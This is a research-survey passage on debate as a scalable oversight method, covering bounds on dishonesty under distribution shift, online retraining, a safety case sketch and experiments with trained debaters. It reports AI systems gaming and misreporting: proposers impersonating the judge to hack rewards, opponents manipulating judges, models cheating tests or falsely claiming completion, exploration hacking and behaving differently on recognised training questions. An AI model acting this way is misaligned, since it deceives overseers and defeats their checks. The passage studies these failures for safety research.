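Most of the bounds so far assume that users draw their questions from D, the distribution that supplied the training questions, but in practice they rarely will. A debater trained on residential leases will be asked about commercial ones, and next year's users will ask about next year's laws. D′ denotes the distribution of users' questions, and H′ the honesty rate on it. The bound on dishonesty then has to include the increase from 1 − H to 1 − H′, which learning theory offers several ways to bound.

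### Three limits on the increase

Suppose the trained proposer stays fixed and each question has the same correct answer whichever distribution it comes from. (A question about the law would have to specify the date.) Then the probability that the proposer answers a given question dishonestly is the same under both distributions, and only the frequencies of the questions change.

The total variation distance, TV(D, D′), is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any one set of questions. At worst, all the added probability falls on questions that the proposer gets wrong, so

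1 − H′ ≤ (1 − H) + TV(D, D′).

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove this with twice the distance and with an extra term for correct answers that differ between the distributions. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version with the distance itself. A different bound assumes that no question is more than B times as likely under D′ as under D. The number B is a limit on the density ratio, and

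1 − H′ ≤ B·(1 − H).

For example, suppose that hard questions make up 1% of D and 50% of D′, and that the distributions are otherwise alike. The total variation distance is 0.49 and B is 50. A proposer that answers every easy question honestly and every hard one dishonestly has a dishonesty rate of 1% on D and 50% on D′. Both bounds give 50%, so both are tight here. The table covers other dishonesty rates on D.

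| Dishonesty on D | Total variation bound | Density ratio bound | Worst case on D′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 54% | 250% (vacuous) | 52% |

Halving the dishonesty rate on D halves the density ratio bound, but the total variation bound never falls below 49%, however low that rate is.

A developer who can tell which questions are hard, and who knows the correct answers to a held-out sample from D, can do better than either bound by weighting each result by the ratio of that kind of question's frequency under D′ to its frequency under D. A hard question gets a weight of 50 and an easy one about 0.5. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the dishonesty rate on D′, but it depends heavily on a few hard questions. A margin of 10 percentage points takes about 375,000 questions from D with Hoeffding's inequality, or about 16,000 with an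 inequality that uses the variance. About 150 questions from D′ itself would give the same margin.

The weights are also hard to find. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) notes that the true ratio is usually unknown, and that correcting with an estimate can be fragile even when the shift seems minor. If hard questions make up 0.5% of D rather than the estimated 1%, their weight should be 100, not 50. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that correction is still possible with only polynomially more data if the ratio stays reasonably bounded for most inputs and both distributions belong to a family that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Mixtures of Gaussians are one such family, but nobody has shown that questions in ordinary language come from such a family.

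### A bound that needs only unlabelled questions

Nobody can estimate total variation distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Ben-David and colleagues therefore replace it with a smaller quantity, which counts only differences that matter to the policy class. Treat each proposer as a fixed rule for answering yes-or-no questions. Take any two proposers in the class and compare how often they disagree on D with how often they disagree on D′. The discrepancy, Δ, is the largest such difference over all pairs. Let λ be the smallest total, over all proposers in the class, of the dishonesty rate on D plus the dishonesty rate on D′. Then every proposer in the class satisfies

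1 − H′ ≤ (1 − H) + Δ + λ.

To prove this, let θ* be the proposer that achieves the smallest total. If θ answers a question from D′ wrongly, then either θ* is wrong too or the two disagree. They disagree at most Δ more often on D′ than on D. On D, they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their dishonesty rates. Combining these bounds gives the formula.

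Δ can be estimated from questions drawn from both distributions, without correct answers. But for a class of VC dimension d and m′ questions from each distribution, the estimate adds 4·√((2d·ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ))/m′) to the bound. This term is 19 percentage points when d = 1 and m′ = 10,000, and for a large network it makes the bound vacuous.

The term λ is a bigger problem than Δ. Suppose a class has two proposers, one that always says a tenant may leave a lease early and one that always says the tenant may not. They disagree on every question under any distribution, so Δ is zero. If every training lease has a break clause and no new lease has one, the first proposer is always right on D and always wrong on D′, and the second is the reverse, so λ is 1. More training questions would not reduce λ, and unlabelled leases could not reveal it, because it depends on the correct answers under D′. Ben-David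 and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled data to estimate λ would not need to rely on the old distribution.

A richer class would contain a proposer that looks for the break clause, which would lower λ. But it would also contain more pairs of proposers that disagree mainly on new questions, so Δ would rise. In the hard-questions example, a class whose proposers can vary their answers to hard questions without changing their other answers has a discrepancy of at least 0.49, no better than the total variation distance.

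Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on classifiers that decide whether a product review is positive. They assumed λ was negligible, left out the sampling term, and estimated the distance by training a classifier to tell reviews of one kind of product from reviews of another. Classifiers trained on reviews of more distant products made more errors on clothing reviews, as the theory predicts. For book and DVD reviews, though, the distance alone was well above one half, so the estimate helped rank sources of training data but didn't guarantee a useful error rate.

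### Questions that training never asks

If D gives zero probability to some kind of question, B is infinite. A proposer that is perfect on D can then be wrong about every question of that kind. Two proposers that agree on everything D can produce and disagree on everything else have the same training records and held-out results, so no statistic from those records can distinguish them. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) finds the same gap in the version of the bound that allows correct answers to differ between distributions. Outside the range of the training data, the old distribution's answers are arbitrary, so the term that compares old and new answers has no definite value.

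A debater's behaviour on questions from a different distribution depends on which policies its architecture, pretraining and optimiser favour among all those that fit the training data. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), asks how each design choice shapes these preferences. The bounds in this section do not take these preferences into account.

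Debate is likely to involve a shift in distribution between training and use. Developers want to use it on questions whose answers people can't check, but they have most reason to trust verdicts on questions people can judge, so they would naturally train on those. UK AISI describes debate and similar methods as ways to reduce harder problems to easier ones on which human judgment is reliable. If the reduction works, developers can include hard questions in training. But the evidence that it works has to come from questions with known answers, which again differ in distribution from the hard ones.

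The alternative is to train on easy questions and hope that honesty carries over to hard ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that developers would then have to predict how a system generalizes, since they can't evaluate it directly on the hard questions. The paper also reports that misbehaviour in current models seems to get worse as tasks get harder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. A model that can recognise training questions may also behave differently on all others, deliberately or not.

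### Labels from the new distribution

Zhu and colleagues, whose compression bound assumes a fixed distribution, also prove a theorem for a shifted one. Suppose someone draws m′ questions from D′, samples n′ answers to each from the finished model, and scores them all. If nobody used these questions to choose the model, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

R′ ≤ R̂′ + (1 + 1/√n′)·√( ln(2/δ) / 2m′ ),

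where R′ is the expected rejection rate on D′ and R̂′ is the rate in the sample. The compression size has dropped out, because the model is fixed before anyone draws the new questions. The theorem is a held-out test on the new distribution. With 4,096 questions and 64 answers to each, the margin is 2.4 points.

Zhu and colleagues computed this bound for all twelve ways of training a student in one of their four domains and testing it in another. In nine cases, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's. The student trained on mathematics did best, with guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge 26 points above the base model's. A student trained on database queries had guaranteed accuracy on mathematics 4 points below the base model's. No one could have predicted this pattern from the training data.

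The theorem assumes that a checker can score any answer to any new question. A program that runs code or compares solutions can do this as easily in a new domain as in the old one. In debate, the judge would do the scoring, so the theorem would bound only the rejection rate on D′. It would bound the dishonesty rate only if the labels were correct answers.

Some correct answers become available with time, as when a forecast comes due or someone runs the experiment. For others, a reply in the discussion of UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) suggests paying larger teams with more expertise to spend longer on a sample of questions. Buhl and colleagues have in mind tasks for their debate-trained system that would each take a person 5 to 15 days. A 10-point margin requires about 150 such tasks, and one person would need roughly three to ten years to work them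 out independently. That would be expensive but not unreasonable for a large developer, if the careful answers are correct.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier studies in which people seemed to oversee AI models successfully with simple protocols. The evaluators knew things the models didn't, which probably contributed to the good results. This advantage shrinks as models improve.

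### Retraining during use

Instead of predicting how a debater will behave on new questions, developers can keep training it on them. This is the approach of the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset. The argument that it is safe rests on four claims:

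1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During use, the error rate doesn't drift past a somewhat larger fraction, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate, published after the sketch, supports the second claim when the theorem's stability conditions hold. To support the third claim, which concerns distribution shift, Buhl and colleagues propose holding a debate on every answer and action during use and retraining the system on the verdicts every k steps. If the questions change, the debaters do worse for a while and then adapt.

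The cost of that adaptation comes from an argument in Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*. Suppose the system makes T decisions, with outputs y₁ to y_T. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if it outputs y at step t and an aligned system makes all later decisions. The stakes, ρ, are the largest possible difference between U_t(y) and U_t(y′) for any step t and any two outputs y and y′. The latency, k, is the number of steps between collecting data and using a system trained on it. The aim is for total utility to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than the order of

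ρk√T.

This shortfall is the regret. To see why training can limit it, write y*_t for the output an aligned system would give at step t. Since U_t(y_t) already assumes aligned decisions from step t + 1 onward, it equals U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}). The total shortfall therefore splits into one piece per decision:

U₁(y*₁) − U_T(y_T) = Σ ( U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t) ).

Each piece is the loss from a single output, which online training tries to reduce. For convex losses, which have no false minima, gradient descent keeps the sum to at most a constant times √T when k = 1. This holds for any sequence of inputs, so new questions need not resemble old ones.

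Christiano assumes a perfect training signal. Debate at equilibrium still errs on a fraction ε′ of cases, and retraining on the same game doesn't remove those errors. Buhl and colleagues therefore suggest a regret of order

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The table sets the constants to 1, the stakes to $1,000 per decision, and ε′ to 1%.

| Decisions (T) | Steps between retraining (k) | Cost of adapting (ρk√T) | Cost of remaining errors (ρε′T) | Most that could be lost (ρT) |
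|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | $1 million | $0.1 million | $10 million |
| 10,000 | 100 | $10 million | $0.1 million | $10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | $10 million | $10 million | $1,000 million |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | $100 million | $10 million | $1,000 million |

With retraining every 10 steps, the guaranteed limit falls from $110 per decision over 10,000 decisions to $20 over a million. With retraining every 100 steps, the bound gives no guarantee for the first 10,000 decisions. We can improve the dependence on k by treating each stretch of k decisions as one decision with stakes ρk. There are T/k stretches, so the standard bound gives ρk·√(T/k), or ρ√(kT). This reduces the $10 million in the second row to $1 million.

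A larger problem is that setting the constants to 1 hides how the regret bound depends on the number of policies. A standard online algorithm that chooses among K policies has regret of about ρ·√(T·ln K / 2). For an 80-bit update, the factor multiplying ρ√T is only about 5. But for a network with 4 billion 16-bit weights, the bound is vacuous for the first 22 billion decisions, just as the union bound was for the first 22 billion debates.

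Christiano acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, but expects something similar to hold in practice. If gradient descent fails to find the best model, that handicaps aligned and misaligned systems alike, and the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Christiano's expectation is reasonable as a claim about averages, and he is willing to revise it if experiments contradict it. But regret is measured against what training can find, so if no policy within its reach would answer next year's questions honestly, a system could have low regret and still be wrong most of the time.

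### Errors that arrive together

A regret bound limits the total loss over many decisions but doesn't limit when the errors occur. This matters for the fourth claim. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error is as harmful as possible, and argue that sabotaging a research project would take some number Z of bad actions within one session. They then compare Z with the number of errors expected at rate ε.

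Suppose a session has 1,000 actions, ε is 1%, and Z is 30. The expected number of errors is 10. If errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be below one in a million. But an average error rate of 1% is also consistent with 30 errors in a third of sessions and none in the rest, or with one session in a hundred in which every action is bad. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to plan across sessions, but a run of difficult questions could still concentrate honest mistakes in one session. So the fourth claim needs a limit on errors per session, which the regret bound doesn't provide.

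The sketch adds a safeguard for the finished paper. Developers train a version of the model to check the paper, hold n debates on whether it contains false claims, and use the paper only if it passes all of them. If a false paper had a 30% chance of passing each debate independently, it would have a 0.24% chance of passing five. But if it passes because the judge believes the same false claim, it will probably pass all five.

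### A judge on unfamiliar questions

Retraining corrects only the errors that the judge catches. If the judge becomes less reliable as the questions change, ε′ rises, and the rise can't be detected from the verdicts. In the last row of the table, a rise from 1% to 20% would increase the cost of remaining errors from $10 million to $200 million.

A commenter on the forum version of UK AISI's sketch worries that debate will push its judges, human or simulated, into this position. A person who has never considered a type of question may give a confused answer or need far more time than the protocol allows. This could happen during training as well as after it, because the debaters choose what the judge sees. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, broadly agrees and hopes for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate leads too far from the questions people usually get right.

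*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* quantifies this concern. Suppose people answer wrongly at most 0.1% of the questions they normally meet. Trained debaters ask the judge whichever questions help them win, and these could all lie within that 0.1%. In terms of the density ratio, B can be as high as 1,000, so a 0.1% error rate on normal questions permits a 100% error rate on the debaters' questions.

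The proposed remedy gives the opponent a limited veto. Before the debate starts, the opponent commits to a rule that selects some questions, and it may then replace the human answer to any of them. The rule may cover at most a fraction ε of normal questions. If both players have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win exactly when it has an argument that would survive any set of human errors of that size. In practice the rule could be a saved copy of the opponent, which the protocol queries about each question and then resets. Checking that the copy doesn't veto too often doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If it vetoes none of 3,000 random normal questions, then with 95% confidence it vetoes at most 0.1% of them.

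The veto can also block true answers. If questions about break clauses make up only 0.05% of normal questions, the opponent can veto all of them, and no honest proposer could win a debate that depends on one. One commenter raises this problem and asks how anyone could verify ε for questions without known answers. A reply suggests raising ε until the system stops being useful and then lowering it slightly. That would base ε on how large it can be while the system stays useful, instead of on how often people are wrong. The post also leaves open how the protocol behaves when the debaters have limited computing power.

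### When one error is ruinous

The argument doesn't work for decisions where a single mistake could be disastrous. The fourth claim then fails by definition, and the third fails because retraining comes after the harm. To keep the chance of any error in 10,000 decisions below 1%, a system would need an error rate of about one in a million. To confirm that rate with a held-out test, the system would have to answer 3 million questions from the right distribution without a mistake.

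Buhl and colleagues suggest applying the training pressure earlier, by having debates assess candidate actions before the system takes any. They also hope for methods of "eliciting bad contexts", or finding situations where a model would misbehave. Developers could then add those situations to the training set, which would bring D closer to D′. Neither method exists in a form that supports a guarantee.

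Even the low-stakes version has gaps, and the sketch concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". It leaves open how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. If that happened, a system could stop improving far from equilibrium, and the first claim would then fail. One critic in the forum discussion argues that a fully general solution would be almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, since it would amount to getting a model to reveal anything it knows that people could verify. In the same discussion, a co-author calls the low-stakes claim the weakest part of the sketch, partly because a persuasive system might talk people out of keeping the safeguards.

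### Open questions and later progress

Several questions in UK AISI's learning theory agenda come directly from these gaps. One is whether developers can maintain an error rate of ε during use, given that online training limits only average regret. Others are whether debates over candidate actions could make high-stakes use possible, and what would restrict the harm a system can do in the remaining ε of cases. Another is whether a system can decline risky questions and still keep regret bounded, since declining reduces its errors but also removes those questions from its training.

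There has been some progress on the first of these. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a false answer has at least a fixed probability of losing on every question (1/16 in the earlier example), so the guarantee doesn't depend on where the question came from. If the operator holds 72 debates on an answer and uses it only if it wins them all, a false answer is accepted less than 1% of the time, while an honest proposer with stable arguments still never loses. The repeated debates replace retraining, but every answer needs 72 of them. The protocol also assumes that the human judgments at the bottom of the debate are correct, which is less certain on unfamiliar questions.

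*Verify to Amplify* bounds the rates of incorrect proofs and of "I don't know" answers, but only for questions from the training distribution.

Bowkis and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the sketch, are less optimistic about using such systems for safety research itself. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are the ones they are least likely to catch. They also raise a problem that the four claims don't address, which is that a safety assessment combines many pieces of evidence and existing debate protocols have no good way to handle correlations between them. Suppose each of three tests would miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all three miss it once in a thousand cases. If they share one mistaken assumption, all three could miss it once in ten cases, and debating each test separately might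 not reveal the problem.

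## Experiments that test trained debaters on held-out questions

A held-out test of frozen debaters gives a confidence interval with no capacity term, but Hoeffding's inequality makes that interval much wider than necessary when failures are rare. A system that fails on a share p of questions has probability (1 − p)^N of passing N independent questions without a failure. This probability is at most e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN is about 3. Testers who see no failures in N questions can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/N, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 3,000 questions, the upper limit is 0.1%, compared with 2.2% from Hoeffding's inequality. One failure raises the limit from 0.1% to 0.16%, and ten raise it to 0.57%.

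As with Hoeffding's inequality, the guarantee no longer holds if the results are used to choose among saved versions. If 20 versions each have a failure rate just above 0.1% and fail independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a perfect score on the same 3,000 questions. The union bound corrects for this by replacing 3 with 3 + ln k for the best of k versions, so the limit for 20 versions is 0.2%. The limit is higher still if each result influences the next round of training. Twenty successive pass-or-fail results can lead to about a million different final systems, so a perfect score for the last one guarantees only a failure rate below 0.56%.

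Counting the judge's rejections in a test bounds R, while counting wrong answers bounds the dishonesty rate directly. An experiment that records both counts on training and held-out questions can distinguish failures to generalize from cases where the judge accepts a wrong answer.

Some experiments measure how well verdicts agree with the truth using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts carry no information about the truth. The earlier debater won 97% of its new debates and was wrong on 10% of questions. The judge's verdicts in those debates were right 92% of the time, but the coefficient is only 0.43. A judge that accepted a random 97% of the same answers would be right 88% of the time and have a coefficient of 0.

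### Debaters who argue for assigned answers

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports an early success with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained to debate reading-comprehension questions. The debaters could read the short story each question was about, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, saw only the passages they quoted. Each of two training rounds used 1,252 questions. The model debated both sides of every question, and each debate branched into four endings, so a round required about 10,000 verdicts.

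On 433 held-out questions, the judge picked the correct answer in about 77% of debates. Training had raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points and the debater's win rate against other saved versions from 31% to 67%. In each debate, the experimenters assigned the correct answer to one debater and the wrong answer to an equally trained opponent, so the results measure the judge's accuracy rather than the debaters' honesty. They also don't give a generalization gap, which would require matching figures for the training questions.

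Refutation contributed surprisingly little to that accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues also trained "consultants", which argue for an assigned answer with no opponent. When the judge read speeches from two consultants that hadn't seen each other's arguments, it was right 75% of the time. One-turn debates, in which neither debater can reply to the other, were as accurate as two-turn debates. The theorems about debate rely on an opponent that finds flaws, but the opponent in these experiments seems to have helped mostly by presenting the other side's evidence.

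The debaters' skills carried over to a different judge. The saved versions' win rates under an untrained GPT-4o judge correlated at 0.98 with their win rates under the training judge. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that more of what they learned was specific to persuading the training judge.

### Proposers who choose their own answers

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests a format much closer to the one in the theorems. It uses reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and opponent. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself.

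The questions were competition-style mathematics problems, split at random into equal halves for training and validation. The proposer wrote a solution, the opponent criticised it within a limit of 50 to 150 words, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the opponent received the rest. Kenton and colleagues used known answers to measure the results, but not in debate training. For comparison, they trained a proposer with the same judge and no opponent, and another with a program that checked its answers.

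| Training | Best accuracy on held-out problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 72.6% | accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Judge and opponent | 74.7% | accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer checker | 77.3% | accuracy levelled off |

At its best, the debate-trained proposer gave wrong answers to 25.3% of new problems. Training with the answer checker, which accepts no wrong final answers, left 22.7% wrong. Most of the errors therefore seem to come from problems that the model didn't learn to solve under any of these rewards, and only about 2.6 points from using a judge and an opponent instead of a checker. The baseline at its peak was 4.7 points worse than training with the checker, and the gap grew as training went on.

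The baseline's later decline was a clear case of reward hacking, in which a policy earns more reward by exploiting errors in how its work is scored. The proposer began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the absent opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Reward rose on both training and held-out problems while accuracy fell, so the proposer had generalized well, but F, the rate of dishonest answers that the judge accepts, had grown.

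With an opponent, verdicts continued to agree with the truth for much longer, and the impersonation didn't appear. A developer who doesn't know the answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so this stability probably matters more than the 2-point gain. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their published 99.87% probability that debate is better is overconfident, because it treats several solutions to one problem as independent. They also used the held-out problems both to choose each run's best saved version and to score it. This reuse affects both methods, so it may not change which one scores higher, but it probably inflates the peak accuracies a little.

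Debate accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and nobody knows why. Kenton and colleagues played proposers and opponents from neighbouring stages of training against each other and found that neither side was clearly improving by the time accuracy levelled off. They also saw no cycles in which old strategies came back. These results are expected near an equilibrium, but the matches only compared policies that training had already found.

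A separate test suggests that part of the problem is the judge. Kenton and colleagues kept the proposer fixed and trained the opponent with known answers. The opponent learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well on held-out problems when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. An opponent may therefore recognise a false answer and still fail to get the judge to reject it.

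### Two ways to exploit a judge

Debate gives the opponent a reason to hack the judge too. In preliminary runs with no word limit, the opponent wrote increasingly long critiques and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that hacking the judge is "probably the default result from training with debate" unless the rules restrict the players. Their word limits prevented it but left the opponent less room to explain a subtle error. The opponent also had to learn alongside the proposer, because preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one.

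Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, where the debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B and the weaker of two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose during training, but the opponent learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. Kenton and colleagues note that the starting model could already solve most of these problems, and they suspect that this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

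The two kinds of hacking move R in opposite directions in the inequality 1 − H ≤ R + F. When the proposer exploits the judge, R falls and F rises, so the verdicts look better as honesty gets worse. When the opponent exploits the judge, R rises because the judge rejects honest answers. A proposer could then be right 90% of the time while the judge rejects 80% of its answers. The inequality would still hold, but it would guarantee almost nothing. In the concurrent experiment, the proposer would have appeared to get worse on a judge-scored test while it was improving.

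Extra turns can partly compensate for a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Verdicts stayed accurate longest when the proposer could answer the critique, and deteriorated fastest when there was no opponent. With the rebuttal, accuracy was nearly as high as in ordinary debate with the stronger judge. Even so, the opponent routinely invented quotations, and the proposer replied in capital letters.

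### When the hack generalizes better than the skill

The most surprising result is that the generalization gap, the difference between training reward and held-out reward, was much larger with the answer checker than with the judge in the main experiment, whether or not there was an opponent. Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison with only 20% of the training problems. With the answer checker, training reward rose faster than in the main experiment, but held-out reward and accuracy were lower. The proposer trained by the judge without an opponent also overfitted, though less.

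They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the problem. A proposer can impersonate the judge on any question, but it can use a trick for counting triangles only on certain problems. If they are right, a small generalization gap in reward is weak evidence of honesty and could even be a warning sign. A compression bound on the rejection rate would have the same weakness, because a hack that works everywhere may also have a short description.

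### How often judges are wrong

These experiments used AI judges on problems with clear-cut answers. The judge's error rate also matters in theory, because Lechner and colleagues found that learning through debate is brittle when verdicts are noisy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measured that rate for people and for several models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a little-known technical subject, such as mirror life, with one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false general belief about the subject.

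Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single expert arguing for an assigned statement made no significant difference. About 90 people judged these debates, so the 95% interval around 57.6% runs from roughly 47% to 68%. Groups that weighted their members' votes by confidence did better, at 65.3%. Individual judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident.

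Among AI judges without implanted beliefs, debate raised accuracy for some and lowered it for others. Accuracy rose from 93% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2. It fell from 72% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B and from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the change for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant.

The observed error rates therefore range from 4% to more than half. The general mistake bound for a class of dimension 10 stops being informative at one misjudged round in 160, or about 0.6%, and even the best of these judges erred more than six times as often as that. This comparison somewhat overstates the judges' errors, because not every wrong verdict is a misjudged round. If the honest debater argued badly, an ideal judge of the same transcript might have reached the same verdict. The observed rates may also underestimate how often judges would err with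 trained debaters, since nobody had trained these debaters to win.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested tactics that debaters might learn from such training. They generated debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias. The rewritten arguments relied on first impressions, logical fallacies, jargon or length, while the story's evidence stayed the same. Among 369 people who each judged one debate, the rewriting shifted verdicts toward the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). It could help a side whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

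None of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect by itself. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so an average attempt at manipulation would probably have a smaller effect. But debate training applies a similar filter by reinforcing whatever sways the judge.

An overall error rate also doesn't distinguish between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. *VeRA* (2026) had a single GPT-5.2 judge assess 195 candidate answers to 58 problems, and 137 of the answers were wrong. Per run, the judge accepted about 25 of the wrong answers (18%) and rejected about 28 of the 58 right ones. A debate system with up to 25 model calls per answer accepted only 3 wrong answers (about 2%) but still rejected 21 right ones (more than a third). Some of the improvement may come from the additional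 computation.

Gains like this depend on the critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate between untrained models helps a weak judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic that has this ability and enough practice at persuasion might also be better at talking the judge out of a correct answer.

### From one subject to another

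Kenton and colleagues consider whether debate's benefits carry over to subjects without checkable answers the most critical open question. The available evidence on transfer comes from reinforcement learning with answer checkers and no opponent. It shows whether a proposer's ability carries over to new subjects, which is a precondition for honesty on those subjects.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects used for training and fell by 3.2 points in other subjects. Changes in those other subjects ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. The models also differed in training method and data, so the cause of these changes is hard to isolate.

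They therefore trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems in mathematics, programming or knowledge-heavy subjects. Overall, none of the three improved significantly outside its own subject. Training on mathematics helped with programming, but training on either made the model worse at knowledge-heavy questions, which included law, medicine and finance. In the mathematics run, the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar subjects widened with more training and then levelled off. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics did slightly better, gaining 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

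Other experiments are more encouraging. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained models on automatically generated puzzles and found that training on algorithmic tasks raised performance in algebra by 29.1% and in geometry by 22.3%. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on other subjects improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, while performance in logic, simulation and tables improved mainly when training included them. It also found that one model trained on all the subjects did about as well in each as a model trained on that subject alone. In the compression study by Zhu and colleagues, nine of the twelve transfers also succeeded.

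These results suggest that transfer works best between subjects that require similar reasoning or that pretraining already covered well. That would weaken the case for training debaters on checkable problems and then using them for open-ended research. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, training on structured problems helped least on unstructured ones. Habits that exploit the judge may transfer more widely if the judge has the same weaknesses in every subject, but nobody seems to have tested this.

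### The missing learning curve

No study appears to have measured how the honesty gap changes with the number of judged debates. This gap is the difference between a proposer's honesty rates on training questions and on new ones. Kenton and colleagues tried two sizes of training set, but the results they discuss for the smaller one are for the answer checker and the proposer without an opponent.

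The closest attempt is by Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They evolved debating instructions for Qwen2.5 models without changing the models' weights, keeping the instructions that won most often and asking a model to write variations on them. The table gives the judge's accuracy on training questions minus its accuracy on test questions, in percentage points, for the 15 most successful instructions.

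| Training questions | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 | 1.5 | −7.1 |
| 5 | −2.8 | −1.9 | −2.3 |
| 10 | −1.1 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| 100 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The gaps shrink as the number of questions grows, but most are negative, meaning that the judge did better on the test questions. The most likely reason is that those questions happened to be easier. Each test set was only as large as its training set, so with three questions, each one counted for 33 points. The published intervals reflect variation among instructions but not variation from which questions were drawn. Reedi and colleagues also evolved instructions that rewarded pairs of debaters for helping the judge find the truth, and these had a gap of 11.7 points for the smallest model at three questions. They conclude that competition to persuade produces skills that generalize better. That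 may be true, but three questions are too few to establish it, and the experiment doesn't test the proposer's honesty because the debaters were assigned sides.

A suitable experiment would let the proposer choose its answers to questions, and the experimenters would know the correct answers but keep them out of training. They would vary the number of questions m and the number of debates per question n separately. For example, 16,000 judged debates could cover 16,000 questions once, 4,000 questions four times or 1,000 questions sixteen times. Another series would keep the 1,000 questions and increase only the number of debates per question. The experimenters should fix the length of training in advance, because if they used the test questions to choose the best saved version, its score on them could overstate how well it does on unseen questions.

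For each training-set size, experimenters could draw two sets of questions, A and B, train one pair of debaters on A and another on B, and test both pairs on both sets. Because both proposers answer the same questions, averaging the two pairs' gaps between trained and held-out questions cancels any difference in difficulty between A and B. Such chance differences can distort results when test sets are small. If the two proposers differ in correctness on a fifth of the questions, two sets of 1,000 would measure the gap to within about 2 percentage points. Repeating the experiment several times would show how much the result depends on randomness in training.

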